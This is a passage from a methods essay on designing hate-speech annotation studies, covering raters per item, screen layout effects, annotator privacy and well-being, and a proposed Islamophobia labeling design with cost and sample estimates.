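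Sixty people per group can establish an average gap, but three labels per post from each group are too few to show which posts cause it. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's estimate of about 20 annotators per post is a better guide for identifying those posts. But if a pool has only 60 Muslims, having 20 of them label each of 1,000 posts means that each person labels an average of about 333 posts. A reasonable compromise is to have many people label a small shared set and a few people label each of the other posts.

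A pilot can help researchers decide how many raters each item needs. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) describes randomly drawing three, four, five or more raters per item, with 100 draws for each number, to find the number at which agreement stops varying much. Researchers should do this separately for each group, because one group may need more raters than the other.

### The question and the screen

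Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to five layouts of the same task, all with the same definitions and 3,000 tweets. Annotators labeled tweets as hate speech 26.8% of the time when the options for hate speech and offensive language were on the same screen, compared with 33.5% when they judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language.

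That difference of almost seven points is as large as many plausible group gaps, so both groups have to see identical screens. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Asking about hate first, on its own screen, takes longer but prevents the other questions from affecting the answer.

Researchers should also ask both groups for their own view, with a question such as "Do you personally consider this post hateful?" If they want outsiders to predict how Muslims would react, they can ask for that afterward.

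### Guidelines and disagreements

Descriptive guidelines suit a study of group differences because a detailed rule can suppress the gap researchers want to measure. A platform still needs to know how annotators label posts under its own rule, so the best design collects labels under both kinds of guidelines for at least some posts. This requires more labels and exposes annotators to more abuse.

The two community datasets have mostly prescriptive guidelines, with different problems. XtremeSpeech counts a passage as "dangerous" only if it meets five criteria, including that the speaker has great influence over the audience. A second annotator checked about half of the passages but saw only the text, and so often couldn't have known who the speaker was. This may partly explain why agreement was only 19% on dangerous passages, compared with 78% on merely derogatory ones.

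For TIDEs, Lameiro and colleagues began with a short list of examples, such as calling trans people mentally ill, and asked annotators to use their own judgment and add to the list. This draws on what the annotators know, but they may have applied different standards to posts labeled early and late.

Lameiro and one other annotator labeled each post and disagreed on 543, about 16%. Nearly half of these were from Tumblr, where the researchers had searched for posts by feminists who reject trans women. The pairs then met to discuss each disputed post. In one post, the writer couldn't understand why people called someone a girl when "he looks like a guy". One annotator thought the post insulted a trans woman, and the other thought it defended a trans man. They settled on "transphobic" because either way the writer was judging someone's gender by appearance.

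These meetings can correct mistakes and let annotators share knowledge of coded terms. But Lameiro led the project and took part in every meeting, so the others may have found it hard to keep disagreeing. The team added notes such as "anti-queer" or "uninformed" to some of the hardest posts, which record why a post was difficult but not which annotator held which view. Keeping both original labels next to the agreed one would take almost no extra work.

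### Experience and attitudes

Recording only annotators' group membership doesn't show why groups label differently. Asking annotators how often they have faced abuse and what kind, how religious they are, what they think about free speech and the targeted groups, and whether they have labeled text before can help explain the differences. Asking them to define a few coded terms in their own words would test their knowledge directly.

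Annotators seem willing to answer basic questions about themselves. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, over 95% filled in the demographic questionnaire. Fewer may answer questions about abuse or prejudice.

Deciding when to ask annotators about their experiences of harassment is harder, because asking just before labeling may change their labels and asking just afterward may change what they remember. A separate survey a week earlier should reduce both problems, but some annotators won't come back to do the labeling.

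### Releasing the labels

A useful dataset release has one table with every label and another with each annotator's attributes, linked by an ID number that each annotator keeps across posts. Prabhakaran and colleagues' framework for testing whether groups share a perspective starts from these two tables. Without persistent ID numbers, researchers can't tell whether a group is strict or just one person in it. Pandita and colleagues report that datasets usually lack them.

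The same number makes annotators easier to identify. Suppose a dataset lists gender in two categories, ethnicity in six and age in five for 60 Muslims. These categories make 60 combinations, so each describes one person on average. A colleague who knows that an annotator took part could then look up everything that person labeled hateful. The risk is highest in very small teams. Both of XtremeSpeech's Kenyan annotators were men, and the project has a public page about its fact-checkers, so if it released individual labels, readers could narrow each one down to two people.

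Wang and colleagues found that anonymization was the ethical concern papers discussed most, but the methods they describe protect the people who wrote the posts. To protect annotators, dataset makers can publish only the annotators' broad groups and require an application to see the remaining details. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) sets access rules and an approval process for a dataset of anti-autistic language, although mainly to prevent misuse. Controlled access slows outsiders who want to check results, and approved users can still leak those details.

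### Reading abuse aimed at oneself

Matching annotators to the group being attacked puts the burden of reading those attacks on its members, while random recruitment spreads it across annotators. A Muslim crowdworker given randomly chosen posts reads attacks on all kinds of people, but in a matched Islamophobia dataset nearly every attack is on Muslims.

Only nine of the papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed discuss the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers. Their measures include mental health support, briefings, regular check-ins and the right to leave at any time. Lameiro and colleagues let annotators stop without penalty, encouraged them to take breaks and spread the work over several sessions, and treated them as members of the research team. Hourly pay probably helped too, since payment per post rewards people for rushing through abusive posts.

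There is little evidence that these safeguards work. Lameiro and colleagues describe theirs in detail but didn't measure distress. Nine people labeled the Arabic sexism dataset in batches of about 240 comments, split into sessions of about 60 comments, and none withdrew. That is weak evidence, because people who need the money may stay even if the work upsets them. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to short or long sessions and ask both groups about distress before the sessions, just after them and a week later.

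If annotators are free to quit and those most hurt by the posts drop out, the ones who remain will make their group look less sensitive than it is. Researchers should report how many annotators from each group dropped out and after how many posts.

### One person speaking for many

When a dataset has only one annotator from a group, that person's opinion is treated as the group's, as with the woman in each Arabic trio and the only Fulani annotator in NaijaHate. This is bad evidence and unfair to the annotators, who may feel obliged to give the answer their community would expect.

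Recruiting more members of each group is the main remedy. It can also help to ask annotators for their personal view and let them answer "I don't know enough to judge". Dataset makers should also publish the spread within each group beside its average. Rizvi held a session in which annotators helped redesign the labeling process and simplified the labels. Such a session lets people contribute knowledge without having to represent everyone like them, but it takes more of their time.

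### A specification for an Islamophobia dataset

The Brexit study compared Muslims from immigrant families with people who were neither Muslims nor immigrants. To separate the effect of religion from that of migration, a dataset also needs Muslims from non-immigrant families and non-Muslims from immigrant families. The invented figures below show the share of posts about Muslims that each group might call hateful.

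| Annotators | If only religion matters | If only migration matters |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim, born abroad | 30% | 30% |
| Muslim, born in the UK | 30% | 20% |
| Not Muslim, born abroad | 20% | 30% |
| Not Muslim, born in the UK | 20% | 20% |

The first and last rows are the same in both columns, so a study with only those two groups can't tell the explanations apart.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
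| Annotators | 240 UK residents from one platform, 60 in each of the four groups |
| Posts | 960 that three people from each group label, and 32 that everyone labels |
| Subjects | A quarter each about Muslims, migrants, Muslim migrants, and unrelated groups |
| Workload | 80 posts each, in four sessions of 20 |
| Main question | "Do you personally consider this post hateful?", alone on the first screen |
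| Written definition | Eight of the shared posts again, after everything else |
| Background survey | A week earlier, including parents' birthplace, ethnicity, religiousness, politics, labeling experience and abuse |
| Public data | Every label, a random annotator number, and which of the four groups the annotator is in |
| Restricted data | All other answers |

Posts about unrelated groups let researchers separate annotators' general strictness from their strictness about attacks on their own group. Posts about Muslims should not mention migration, and posts about migrants should not contain signs of religion.

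Collecting posts by keyword alone would miss coded attacks. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) began with well-known anti-Muslim terms, and its annotators found more while labeling. A pilot with Muslim advisers could find such terms before the main collection. The sample also needs harmless posts by Muslims to show whether non-Muslim annotators mistake them for hate.

Pay is a small part of the cost. If each person needs two hours, including breaks and the survey, paying 240 people $20 an hour costs $9,600. Recruiting enough people from each group is harder. If 6% of the pool is Muslim and half of those people were born in the UK, finding 60 UK-born Muslims means screening about 2,000 people.

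Under the earlier assumptions about how much individuals vary, this design would have about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gap between Muslims and non-Muslims on posts about Muslims. That gap would have to be about 13 points larger among migrants than among non-migrants for the design to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

Apparent differences between Muslims and non-Muslims could still be due to ethnicity, because many British Muslims have South Asian backgrounds. Recruiting South Asian Hindus, Sikhs and Christians for the non-Muslim groups, and Muslims from other backgrounds, would weaken the correlation between religion and ethnicity in the sample. Researchers can't assign religion or birthplace at random, though, so UK-born Muslims may still differ from the other groups in ways the survey doesn't cover.
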